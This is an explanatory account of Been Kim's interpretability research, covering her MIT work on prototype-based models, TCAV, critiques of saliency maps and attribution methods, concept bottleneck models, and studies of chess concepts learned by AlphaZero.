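# Been Kim's career in interpretability research, from MIT to Google DeepMind

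## Training at MIT: from robot mapping to models that explain by example

Been Kim is a machine-learning researcher who works on interpretability, the study of how to help people understand what machine-learning models do and why. She earned a master's degree in 2010 and a PhD in 2015, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to DeepAI's online profile *Been Kim*, she worked at the Allen Institute for AI from 2015 to 2017 and joined Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, in 2017. Google merged Brain into Google DeepMind in 2023, where Kim lists her title as senior staff research scientist.

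A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. To train one, an engineer chooses a general form of calculation with many adjustable numbers, then runs a procedure that changes those numbers until the outputs fit the examples. The trained model is that calculation with its numbers fixed. If there are only a few numbers, a person can understand what each one does. A loan formula, for example, might add three points for each year in a job. A neural network has many layers of simple units that pass weighted sums to one another, and a single weight usually doesn't match any concept that people have a word for. Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think* (2019) gives the example of Deep Patient, a 2015 system at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York that identified patients at risk of conditions such as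 liver cancer and schizophrenia. Nobody could tell exactly which features of the data the network relied on, because what it had learned was spread across many layers of units, each with hundreds or thousands of connections.

Researchers can build an inherently interpretable model, which is designed so that people can follow it from input to output, or they can leave a trained model unchanged and produce a post-hoc explanation of it. Kim drew this distinction in *Ask a Techspert*, an interview for Google's blog (Åkerman, 2020). In an inherently interpretable model the explanation is part of the calculation, but somebody has to build that model and persuade people to use it. A post-hoc explanation works on models already in use, but it is separate from the model and can misdescribe it. Kim's doctoral work was on inherently interpretable models, unlike most of the work that later made her known.

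### From robots to Rudin's course

Kim comes from South Korea. She told Åkerman that she grew up without many opportunities and considered herself very lucky to get a scholarship to MIT, where she started in robotics. Her master's thesis in Aeronautics and Astronautics, *Multiple relative pose graphs for cooperative mapping* (Kim, 2010), examines how several robots can build one map together while each keeps track of its own position. John Leonard was her adviser.

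Kim, Kaess and colleagues, including Leonard and the MIT roboticist Seth Teller, published the conference version of that work as *Multiple Relative Pose Graphs for Robust Cooperative Mapping*. Each robot records its path as a chain of positions. When one robot detects another, or when both scan the same stretch of wall at different times, the program adds a link between the two chains. Before the first link, the program has no good estimate of where one robot's map sits relative to the other's, and a bad guess can leave the calculation stuck on a wrong answer. So the researchers let each robot keep its own coordinates and added one unknown per robot, an "anchor" for the offset of its whole path, which the program calculates along with the positions. They tested the method in a loading dock at MIT with a small helicopter, whose camera detected a checkerboard fixed to a ground robot.

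None of this work concerned explanation. Kim then worked as a software engineer at MathWorks, which makes the technical-computing program MATLAB. Lessie AI's *Been Kim*, another online profile, dates the job from September 2010 to January 2012 and the start of the PhD to February 2012.

Her doctoral supervisor, again in Aeronautics and Astronautics, was Julie Shah, who was interested in how people on fire crews and in field operations make decisions. Kim turned to interpretability through Cynthia Rudin, a statistician at MIT's business school who would later argue against explaining black boxes at all where the stakes are high. In the acknowledgements of her thesis, *Interactive and Interpretable Machine Learning Models for Human Machine Collaboration*, Kim (2015) recalls that her first course in the PhD programme was Rudin's on machine learning, and that Rudin's passion for building models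 useful to practitioners inspired her own work on interpretable ones. Rudin joined the thesis committee, as did Randall Davis, who in the 1970s had built TEIRESIAS, a program that let experts correct its rules through questions and answers. Kim considers TEIRESIAS one of the closest precedents for her own project, but complained that such systems learned nothing from large data sets. Finale Doshi-Velez, later a frequent co-author, was a reader of the thesis, and Kim also thanks Teller for mentoring her throughout her time at MIT.

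Kim's thesis starts from the premise that models are good at computing over data at the most detailed level, while people are better at drawing general knowledge from experience and applying it in other fields. She wanted systems that combine the two "to accomplish what neither can do alone". She also wanted the intended users, emergency planners and doctors, to be able to work with a model without knowing machine learning. Designers therefore have to build models that take in experts' knowledge from the way they already work and present results in a form they already think in.

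### Inferring a plan from a meeting

Kim began by studying communication from people to machines. Disaster-response teams increasingly plan using web tools with a chat window, and a program that could infer the team's decisions from the chat might help with the plan. She recruited 48 pairs of people and asked each pair to plan a rescue by text chat. In one scenario, radioactive material has leaked on a floor of eight rooms, each with a patient to assess or a valve to repair, and a robot must inspect a room before any person enters. Partway through, the pair learns that one of the two robots is out of action. In the other scenario, police and fire crews must deal with two fires, a street robbery and several crime hot-spots at once.

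The leak scenario alone allows more than a trillion plans, and the chats were short and messy. On average, 36 percent of the actions people mentioned never reached the final plan. Kim's model treats the conversation as noisy evidence about a hidden plan. A separate program runs a logical check on whether a candidate plan reaches the goal without breaking the rules. Valid plans start with a higher probability, though invalid ones stay possible. The model's accuracy averaged 86 percent, on a score that combines getting the right actions, leaving out rejected suggestions and putting the actions in the right order. Removing the logical check lowered the score from 86 to 65 percent in the leak scenario before the announcement, but by only four points in the police scenario.

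The 86 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds because four human analysts translated the chats into the formal notation that the model takes as input. Kim also started the model's search two to five moves away from the true plan, which nobody would know in a real emergency. The experiment provides much stronger support for combining logic with probability than for the idea that a program could follow a meeting without human help.

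### The Bayesian Case Model

The centre of the thesis is the Bayesian Case Model, which conveys information the other way, from machine to people. Kim developed it with Rudin and Shah and published it at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2014. Like many earlier methods, it sorts unlabelled data into groups. A standard method, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), describes each group by a list of features with probabilities, and the reader has to guess what the group is. Kim based her alternative on studies of experienced decision-makers, including fire officers, who match a new situation to a typical case they remember. Her model describes each group by a prototype, a real example from the data chosen to represent the group, and a "subspace", the few features that matter for that group.

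Underneath is a made-up story about where the data came from:

- For each group, pick one item from the data at random as the prototype.
- For each feature, flip a weighted coin to decide whether it matters in this group.
- Give every possible value of a feature a weight λ. If the feature matters, give the value that the prototype has a weight of λ(1 + c) instead, where c is a large number.
- Build each item as a mixture of groups, drawing each of its features from one group according to those weights.

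Training works backwards from the data. The program starts with random guesses about the groups, prototypes and subspaces, then repeatedly revises each in light of the others. It has to find them together because, as Kim told MIT News for *Computers that teach by example*, "You have to pick a good prototype to describe a good subspace", and the prototype makes sense only with the right subspace.

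One of Kim's data sets consisted of recipes reduced to their ingredients. For one group, the program chose as its prototype a recipe titled "Generic chili recipe", which contained beer, chili powder, cumin, garlic, meat, oil, onion, pepper, salt and tomato. The subspace was beer, chili powder and tomato. If the data record each ingredient as present or absent, and λ = 1 and c = 50, the values Kim used on images of handwritten digits, then "beer present" has a weight of 51 and "beer absent" a weight of 1. Before any adjustment to the data, the probability that a recipe drawn from this group contains beer is therefore about 98 percent. Garlic is in the prototype but outside the subspace, so both its weights are 1 and its presence and absence are equally likely. A subspace marks what the members of a group have in common, which may not distinguish them from other groups. For example, the prototype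 of the pasta group also contains tomato.

Tying a group to a real example also rules out descriptions that match no one in the group. MIT News gives the case of a population in which most voters are registered Democrats, but most people who voted in the last primary voted in the Republican one. A list of common features could describe the typical voter as a Democrat who voted in the Republican primary. Probably no one fits that description, so it couldn't be a prototype, which has to be a real member of the group.

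To test whether prototypes help people, Kim gave each of 24 participants 16 ingredient lists and asked them to assign every list to one of four to six groups. Half of the questions showed the ingredients of a prototype for each group, and the other half showed the same number of top ingredients from LDA. Participants were right 85.9 percent of the time with prototypes and 71.3 percent with LDA, a gap of 14.6 percentage points. MIT's "more than 20 percent better" refers to the relative gain (85.9 divided by 71.3), not percentage points. Participants took about as long to answer either way and expressed no clear preference.

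I would put more weight on this result than on the meeting experiment because Kim made the comparison fair to the older method, LDA, by rerunning it until its groups were recognisable. But participants saw the prototypes without the recipe names or the subspaces. The experiment is therefore evidence that a real example works better than a list of common features, but not evidence about the subspaces, which are half of what was new in the model. Sorting recipes, which Kim chose because it takes no training, is also very different from medicine or firefighting.

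### Letting people correct the groups

Data can often be grouped in several ways that are equally good by a model's own measure, but a user may strongly prefer one of them. Kim's example is a shop that could group its customers by what they buy or by where they live, and whose sales staff already work by region. With Elena Glassman, Brittney Johnson and Shah, she built a version of the model that users can correct. *iBCM* (Kim, Glassman and colleagues, 2015) described it two months before the thesis. Users can choose a different example as a prototype or mark a feature as important or unimportant, and they state how confident they are. A "somewhat confident" correction makes the requested change more likely, while a "very confident" one overrides the data, and the program displays a message if the two conflict.

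In a first test, 24 people grouped simple shapes that differed in outline, pattern and sometimes colour. They said how they wanted the shapes grouped, rated the grouping that the ordinary model had picked, corrected it, and rated the result. Ratings rose in all eight conditions. The test shows that people can work the controls, but the ratings were almost certain to rise, because Kim had designed the data to have several equally good groupings and the ordinary model had no information about which one a person wanted.

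The more realistic trial was with twelve teachers of introductory Python, a programming language. Hundreds of students may submit different solutions to the same exercise, and teachers often write their marking scheme after looking at a small random sample. Glassman's earlier tool OverCode turned the programs into features, such as which keywords and variables they contain. Each teacher then had ten minutes per exercise to list the approaches that students had taken, sometimes with the interactive model and sometimes with a version that had only a button for a fresh grouping. (Though Kim presents the system as an aid to grading, she told the teachers not to grade anything; the task was to prepare a review session.)

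The teachers preferred the interactive model, with statistically significant results on 12 of the 15 survey questions. They agreed most strongly that it helped them explore the full range of submissions. They did not report seeing significantly more types of submission, and the reported gain in productivity fell just short of significance. These results are the questionnaire answers of twelve teachers, not an assessment of the lists they wrote. One teacher said the button-only version had given them fewer insights, "but I was more sure of them".

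### What the thesis left open

Kim later applied similar models to messier data. Her biography for a 2018 conference, Stanford Law School's *Been Kim*, mentions data on autism spectrum disorder and 15 years of crime records from the city of Cambridge. But nothing in the thesis involves a deep neural network. Kim reports that the Bayesian Case Model loses no accuracy compared with LDA, a closely related model, on handwritten digits and newsgroup posts. On the digits, it scored about 77 percent and LDA about 76. These experiments could not show whether a model that explains itself by example could match the networks that were then coming to dominate image and speech recognition.

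In her last chapter, Kim proposed another approach as one idea for future work. A module added to an existing model could learn explanations of how the model's outputs relate to its inputs. She suggested that this might avoid the complexity of the model's internals. The approach resembles one way people try to understand very complicated systems.

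## The Allen Institute and Google Brain: explaining networks that already exist

After MIT, Kim became a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, and an affiliate faculty member in computer science at the University of Washington. A speaker biography from the conference MLconf lists both jobs, and the profile site Humantic AI dates both from August 2015 to April 2017. Her thesis had relied on the idea that one well-chosen example can stand for a group, and her best-known paper from the Allen Institute period is about how relying on such examples can go wrong.

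### Showing the exceptions

In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (2016), Kim, Khanna and Koyejo argued that prototypes alone rarely convey what a complex data set contains. They explained in their conference slides that people tend to over-generalise. Someone who sees three photos of spaniels sitting on grass won't guess that the collection also has spaniels in costume. So they proposed showing prototypes alongside "criticisms", which are real examples that the prototypes represent badly.

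Their program, MMD-critic, starts from a measure of how similar any two items are. It picks prototypes one at a time so that the chosen set resembles the whole data set as closely as possible. Then it calculates a gap for every remaining item x:

gap(x) = average similarity of x to all the data − average similarity of x to the prototypes

A large gap, whether positive or negative, marks a region that the prototypes under-represent or over-represent. The program chooses its criticisms from the items with the largest gaps and favors a varied set. For two dog breeds, it chose dogs in motion, dogs in costume and a black-and-white photo.

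The evidence that criticisms help people is thin. In a pilot study, four men assigned animal photos to one of six groups, such as red fox or kit fox. They were right 87.5 percent of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75 percent with prototypes alone and 55 percent with randomly chosen examples. They were slower with criticisms than with prototypes alone. Each man answered 18 scored questions across four conditions, so if the questions were split evenly, the gap between 87.5 and 75 percent comes to about two answers. In slides for a journal club, Jitkrittum (2017) listed the number of participants among his questions about the paper. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) tested a rival way of choosing examples and found that MMD-critic scored slightly lower with criticisms (50.64) than without them (53.18).

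### What would count as evidence

Most papers on interpretability at the time had no better evidence. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that the field largely relied on "you'll know it when you see it". For instance, a researcher might declare that decision trees are interpretable and then publish a method for building better ones without testing whether people could understand them.

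Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability as the ability to explain something, or present it in understandable terms, to a human. They did not think every system needs it. A program that sorts post by postal code doesn't, because people have tested it thoroughly in use. Interpretability is needed when people can't fully specify what they want from a system. For example, a hospital might train a model to control cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will take the drugs. Doshi-Velez and Kim called this "incompleteness" and distinguished it from uncertainty, which engineers can measure and use in calculations. An explanation can help people notice what they left out of the stated goal.

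They then sorted evaluations into three levels:

- **Application-grounded:** experts do the real task, or part of it. Doctors diagnose patients with the explanation, and researchers check whether they make fewer errors. Explanations written by other people are the baseline to beat.
- **Human-grounded:** lay people do a simplified task. They might see an explanation and an input and have to predict the model's output, or say what would have to change for the output to change.
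- **Functionally-grounded:** nobody is asked anything. Researchers measure a stand-in for interpretability, such as how few features a model uses.

The last level requires few resources, but it depends on the others. A shorter decision tree is evidence of progress only if someone has already shown that people follow shorter trees better. By this scheme, Kim's recipe test at MIT was human-grounded, and her trial with Python teachers was closer to application-grounded. The paper became a standard reference, but *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) counted it among earlier calls for rigour and made another, because researchers had since found technical flaws in several popular methods.

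### Why Kim turned to trained models

Kim joined Google Brain in 2017, in April if Humantic AI's dates are right. Åkerman places her on Google's People + AI Research team (PAIR). Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, who are known for data visualisation and became her co-authors, led PAIR within Brain, according to a speaker page from the software company RStudio.

Her research changed direction at about the same time. In her 2018 biography for Stanford Law School, she described her focus as methods for "already-trained models" and her work on interpretable models as earlier research. When Quanta Magazine asked her in 2019 why she didn't make systems interpretable from the beginning, she answered that models nobody had designed to be understood were already doing important jobs, many of them at Google. She said "Well, good luck with that" to anyone who proposed replacing them.

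She also set a lower bar for understanding than her thesis had. She told Quanta that she would rather cut down a tree in her garden with a chainsaw than a handsaw, even though she doesn't fully understand how a chainsaw works, because the manual tells her how not to cut her finger. On this view, interpretability for responsible use means understanding a tool well enough to use it safely. If researchers failed at this, she said, "we might just drop" AI altogether. She cited as a precedent the expert systems of the 1980s, which did some jobs more cheaply than people but which, she said, nobody uses now. She admitted that a repeat looked unlikely given the hype and money in AI.

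### Testing with Concept Activation Vectors

Her main contribution to this programme was TCAV, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced. Most explanations of image networks at the time were saliency maps: pictures of the pixels that supposedly mattered to a prediction. But people don't think in pixels, and a map covers only one image. TCAV measures how sensitive a whole class of predictions is to a concept that the user chooses. To find out whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras, a user would go through these steps:

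1. Collect photos of striped things (30 per concept were enough in one experiment) and a batch of random photos.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the output of every unit in one layer. Each photo becomes a list of numbers, or a point in a space with one dimension per unit.
3. Find the flat boundary that best separates the striped points from the random ones. The direction at right angles to it, towards the striped side, is the "concept activation vector".
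4. For each zebra photo, calculate whether the network's raw score for "zebra" would rise or fall if the layer's output moved a tiny step in that direction. This rate of change is a directional derivative.
5. Count the zebra photos for which it is positive. Their share of all the zebra photos is the TCAV score.
6. Repeat with fresh random photos, typically 500 times, and test whether the scores differ reliably from 0.5.

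As an example with invented numbers, suppose the layer has only two units and the direction for stripes is (0.6, 0.8). For one zebra photo, the zebra score rises at a rate of 2 with the first unit's output and 1 with the second's. The derivative along the stripes direction is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0, so a step in that direction raises the score. For another photo, the rates are 1 and −2, and the derivative is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0. If 90 of 100 zebra photos have positive derivatives, the TCAV score is 0.9.

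The last step is needed because any set of photos, even a random one, produces some direction. If the score for stripes stays near 0.9 from run to run, the concept passes. If "dotted" scores 0.8 in one run and 0.2 in the next, the average is about 0.5 and the user discards the concept. In one layer of a real network, "dotted" scored high for zebras until the test removed it.

The TCAV score is the share of images with a positive derivative, regardless of how large the derivatives are. A concept that slightly raises every zebra image's score gets a TCAV score of 1.0, while one that greatly raises 90 percent of them gets 0.9. A high TCAV score therefore means that the effect is consistent, but the effect may be small. Kim described the score more loosely to Quanta, as how much the probability of a prediction increases when the user adds pictures of the concept, but TCAV doesn't measure that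 increase.

Kim and colleagues tried TCAV on GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used image networks of the time. As expected, the concept "red" was relevant to "fire engine" and "stripes" to "zebra". More worryingly, "female" was highly relevant to "apron", though nobody had trained the networks to recognise gender.

A better test needs a known right answer, so the researchers trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with words written on them, varying how often the word matched the picture. They then removed the words to see how much each network had depended on them. TCAV scores closely tracked the answer for cabs and cucumbers, the two classes they report. Fifty online workers who looked at saliency maps of such networks identified the more important cue only 52 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent, and they were about as confident when wrong as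 when right. This is strong evidence against relying on the maps, but it isn't a fair comparison of the two methods, because the researchers didn't ask the workers to interpret TCAV scores.

The researchers also applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The model often graded mild cases as moderate, and TCAV showed that a sign of moderate disease, a type of aneurysm, was influencing its "mild" grade. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight, but TCAV gave her no way to do so.

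A more basic limitation is that the direction captures whatever the example photos have in common. When the researchers ranked photos of stripes by closeness to the concept "CEO", pinstripes came top, presumably because CEOs often wear pinstriped suits. If most photos of striped things also showed grass, a high score for stripes might reflect the grass instead. Kim worked on this problem with Yash Goyal, Amir Feder and Uri Shalit in a paper she sums up on her website as "Make TCAV causal." Establishing cause requires changing the concept while leaving the rest of the picture alone, which is hard to do with photographs.

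TCAV also tests only the concepts that users think of. Kim told Quanta that this was partly a virtue, because doctors already had lists of concepts they cared about and wanted to test those rather than receive a list from a machine. In 2019, she worked with Amirata Ghorbani and others to develop a method that finds concepts automatically. But in 2022, Julius Adebayo, Michael Muelly, Hal Abelson and Kim published a paper on the limits of post-hoc explanations. By Kim's summary, existing methods can test for a misleading correlation that the user already suspects, but many of them can't help with one that nobody has thought of. This is a serious gap for safety, since unsuspected flaws are the most likely to remain until a model is in use.

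### Checking the field's own tools

Kim had also helped develop SmoothGrad, a saliency method that averages the maps from many noisy copies of an image. A year later she co-wrote the best-known criticism of such maps, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which tested whether the maps depend at all on what a network has learned.

They used two tests. In one, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. In the other, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them. That network did no better than guessing on new images. A map that explains what a network learned should change a lot in both tests.

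Plain gradients, which show how much a small change in each pixel would change the score, passed. GradCAM, which works from one of the network's last layers, also passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps barely changed however many layers the researchers scrambled. Integrated Gradients, one of the most popular methods, had mixed results. A bird's outline stayed visible after many layers had been scrambled, but the map no longer agreed with the original on which pixels counted for or against the prediction. The outline remained because methods of this kind multiply their values by the input image. Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that an edge detector, which involves no trained model, produces images strikingly similar to some saliency maps. People had been judging the maps by whether they looked sensible, but a bird's outline looks sensible whatever the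 network is doing.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the test's outcome depends on the images. If a picture contains a single digit on a black background, almost any method will highlight the digit, whether or not the network is trained. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reported that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified test when the images combine several objects. So the 2018 failures don't prove that a method is useless everywhere. Passing is also weak evidence that a method works, since a map can change with the network and still misdescribe it.

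*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), which Kim wrote with Bilodeau, Jaques and Pang Wei Koh, uses proof instead of experiments. It covers feature attribution methods that are both "complete" and "linear". A complete method gives scores that add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline, such as an all-black image. When features don't interact, a linear method scores each one as if it were alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, both very popular methods, have these properties, and their supporters had presented them as strengths.

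The problem is easiest to see in two hypothetical models that estimate an applicant's chance of getting a loan from income alone, with zero income as the baseline. In model A, the chance rises steadily from 20 percent at zero to 60 percent at $50,000 and keeps rising. In model B, it also starts at 20 percent, but climbs to 80 percent at $40,000 and then falls, passing 60 percent at $50,000. For an applicant earning $50,000, any complete method gives income a score of 40 points in both models, even though earning more would raise the applicant's chance in A and lower it in B.

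Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this happens in general. For any two ways a model might behave near an input, a moderately rich class of models, such as neural networks, contains models that behave in each way and get identical attributions. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore has no guarantee of doing better than a random guess. The researchers also trained networks on eight standard data sets, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. These results matter because the theorem is about the worst case, and the methods might have worked better on real networks.

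Several options remain despite the theorems. Plain gradients are reliable for very small changes, and most methods work if the model is linear. Users can also skip attribution and query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would be enough to check whether any of ten pixels in a watermark affects the output, catching a real effect more than 90 percent of the time with no false alarms, if the output can't change too abruptly. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proves its own impossibility result for much simpler functions, says they offer no clear way forward. That is a little unfair given the query method, though the number of queries needed grows quickly as features are added. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones. The theorems don't cover TCAV, but its derivatives, like plain gradients, describe only very small changes.

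### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin, who had introduced Kim to the subject, drew a more radical conclusion. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that the field should give up post-hoc explanation for decisions that can badly hurt people and use inherently interpretable models instead.

Rudin's central argument is that a post-hoc explanation has to be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user can't tell which. Even one that always gives the same output as the model might use different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that included race,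 then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks it may depend only on things that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. An explanation like ProPublica's could lead a defendant to believe that the model predicted his arrest because he is black, when it never used his race.

Rudin also denied that opaque models are generally more accurate. With data in tables, where each column already means something, she found that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicts arrests in Broward County, Florida, about as well. The complexity also causes mistakes, because if clerks mistype one answer in a hundred, more than half of the 130-item forms will contain an error. Rudin suggested banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate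 interpretable model exists. A weaker alternative would require organisations to report how accurate an interpretable model would be.

Rudin conceded that interpretable models take more skill and computation to build, and that a company can't easily charge for a model made of three rules anyone can copy. She accepted that some application might need a black box, but said she had never encountered one.

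Kim never claimed that explaining a black box is better than not having one. She and Rudin disagreed partly about whether people can be made to replace working systems. Kim thought they couldn't and asked what to do next, while Rudin wanted regulators to require them to. They also had different problems in mind. The chainsaw analogy assumes that the tool you can understand is much slower, and Rudin denies that interpretable models have such a disadvantage on tables of criminal records. The assumption is more plausible for photographs of retinas, for which nobody had a three-rule model, though Rudin thought some interpretability could be built into image models too without loss of accuracy.

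The purpose of an explanation also matters. Kim told Quanta that interpretability is meant to reveal when a system isn't safe to use, not to create trust. An imperfect method can do that, because finding one real flaw is useful even if the method misses others. But it can't justify a particular person's prison sentence. Rudin has the stronger case there, and the saliency tests and impossibility theorems that Kim co-wrote support it further.

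### Building concepts in

In 2020 Kim returned to models built to be interpretable, this time with neural networks. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which she wrote with the Stanford researcher Percy Liang and others, splits a network into two parts. The first estimates concepts that a radiologist would use, such as bone spurs, from an X-ray. The second predicts the severity of arthritis from those estimates alone. Whether the parts were trained separately or together, the error on the final task was comparable to that of an ordinary network. Kim says the purpose of building in concepts is to let people control the influential ones. Unlike the eye doctor who wanted to adjust her model, a doctor who sees that this model has wrongly detected a bone spur can correct it, and the prediction changes accordingly.

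The method requires someone to label the concepts in the training data, and *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) lists this as one of the method's main limitations. Later versions avoid the labeling by taking concepts from models trained on both images and text.

A harder problem is leakage. Training makes each estimate predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from carrying other information too. In principle, the second part of the model could use the difference between bone-spur values of 0.70 and 0.71 to identify which hospital took the X-ray. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) proposes also requiring that the concept predict the estimate, so that the estimate can't carry other information.

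The tests of TCAV and saliency maps described here used image networks that are now outdated, but work on concepts continues. Researchers have built concept bottlenecks for large language models, and *Relational Bottleneck Models* appeared in November 2026. Researchers still disagree about leakage, which at least one recent position paper defends. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) addresses Rudin's worry for bottlenecks added to networks after training. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) examines whether the models help people make decisions, the kind of test Doshi-Velez and Kim called for in 2017.

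## Google Brain to Google DeepMind: learning from machines and talking with them

Around 2020, Kim's research changed direction again. She kept building and testing explanation tools, but she writes on her website that she also wants to study the nature of machine-learning models "compared to humans". With Emily Reif, Martin Wattenberg and Samy Bengio, she found that neural networks, like human vision, can treat an outline with gaps as a complete shape. With Shayegan Omidshafiei and others, she observed groups of interacting AI agents as if they were "a new species in the wild". Such studies can overturn assumptions that toolmakers rely on. For example, Peter Hase, Kim and two colleagues found no correlation between where a language model stores a fact and where to edit it, although it seems natural that knowing the first would tell you the second.

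In 2022 Kim gave a keynote at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and published its introduction as an essay, *Beyond interpretability*. Her later papers reuse its diagram of two overlapping circles, one for the concepts people have (H) and one for those machines have (M). TCAV works in the overlap, because the user has to supply the concept. Kim now wanted to explore the part of M outside H. The usual example in her papers is move 37 by DeepMind's program AlphaGo, in the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised both Lee and the commentators, and people still discuss it.

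*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), on which Kim is the last author, explains why such knowledge is worth extracting. A system that diagnoses cancer better than doctors is useful in itself, but doctors who learned the reasons for its diagnoses could combine them with their own ability to generalise, and might make breakthroughs.

They looked for this knowledge in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess far better than any person. Kim began working on AlphaZero while DeepMind and Google Brain were separate groups, and the 2021 preprint of the first study lists her at Brain. The preprint of the second study, from October 2023, came after the merger and lists her at Google DeepMind, as does a paper from October 2025.

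### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win, and a search program uses those estimates to explore possible continuations. Because AlphaZero never saw a human game, it was a good test of whether a network develops human concepts without being exposed to them. The first study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), investigated this question.

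The researchers chose more than 100 concepts that a program can calculate from a position, such as whether a player still has both bishops. For each concept, they trained a "probe", a weighted sum of the outputs of one layer, to predict the concept's value. They trained it on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on new ones. If the probe predicts well, the layer contains the information in an easily readable form. They repeated this for every layer and for versions of the network saved throughout training. They also ran the probes on the raw position and on an untrained network, because some concepts are easy to read off the board without any skill at chess.

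Many concepts were hard to detect in AlphaZero's network until about step 32,000 of the 1 million training steps. They then emerged quickly, mostly in the first half of the network. A separate analysis tested which concepts best predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of who was winning. The number and value of the pieces mattered early in training, and king safety and mobility mattered later. The relative values of the pieces ended up close to those in chess textbooks.

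Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, reached a similar conclusion by studying games between saved versions of AlphaZero before he saw the other results. He thought that the version from 16,000 steps had a crude understanding of what pieces are worth, that the one from 32,000 steps had a solid one, and that later versions were better at judging attacks on the king.

AlphaZero's play still developed differently from human play. People in the earliest recorded games almost always opened by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and later players tried more openings, whereas AlphaZero started with all first moves equally likely and narrowed them down. Its choices also varied between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a famous opening, AlphaZero strongly preferred one reply for Black in two of the four runs and another reply in the other two. Experts consider both replies about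 equally good.

A probe can show that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it to choose a move. It also finds only the concepts that researchers thought to look for. When McGrath and colleagues searched for patterns without specifying concepts first, they couldn't explain most of the patterns they found in the later layers. Those unexplained patterns might have contained something new to people.

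### Teaching the grandmasters

In the second study, published in PNAS in 2025, Schut and colleagues tried to find such concepts and teach them to people. When AlphaZero searches from a position, it chooses one line of play and rejects others. The researchers assumed that a concept often explains the choice and that, as in TCAV, the concept is a direction in one of the network's layers. They therefore looked for directions that consistently separate the chosen line from the rejected ones.

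Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer has two units. The first outputs 3 in the chosen line and 1 in a rejected line, while the second outputs 1 and 2. A direction that counts only the first unit scores the chosen line higher, so it could represent something AlphaZero plays to achieve. A direction that counts only the second scores the chosen line lower, so it could represent something AlphaZero plays to avoid. The real program requires the same ordering at every step of the line and against several rejected lines. It also favours directions that use few units, since a concept should leave out irrelevant information.

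To find advanced ideas, the researchers searched only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the candidates twice:

- **Can another program learn it?** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one less than 20 percent of the time on positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
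- **Is it new?** They checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the direction more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1 percent of the rest.

About 17 of every 1,000 candidate concepts would pass both filters. The second filter shows that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, which doesn't prove that no person has thought of it. Schut and colleagues accept that the elements of these concepts are often familiar and say the novelty is in how AlphaZero combines them.

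In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved White's bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the same square. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, but here the advanced pawn left Black's king exposed. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn move.

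The four players were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each received a different set of three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each test. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published scores don't identify the players:

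| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

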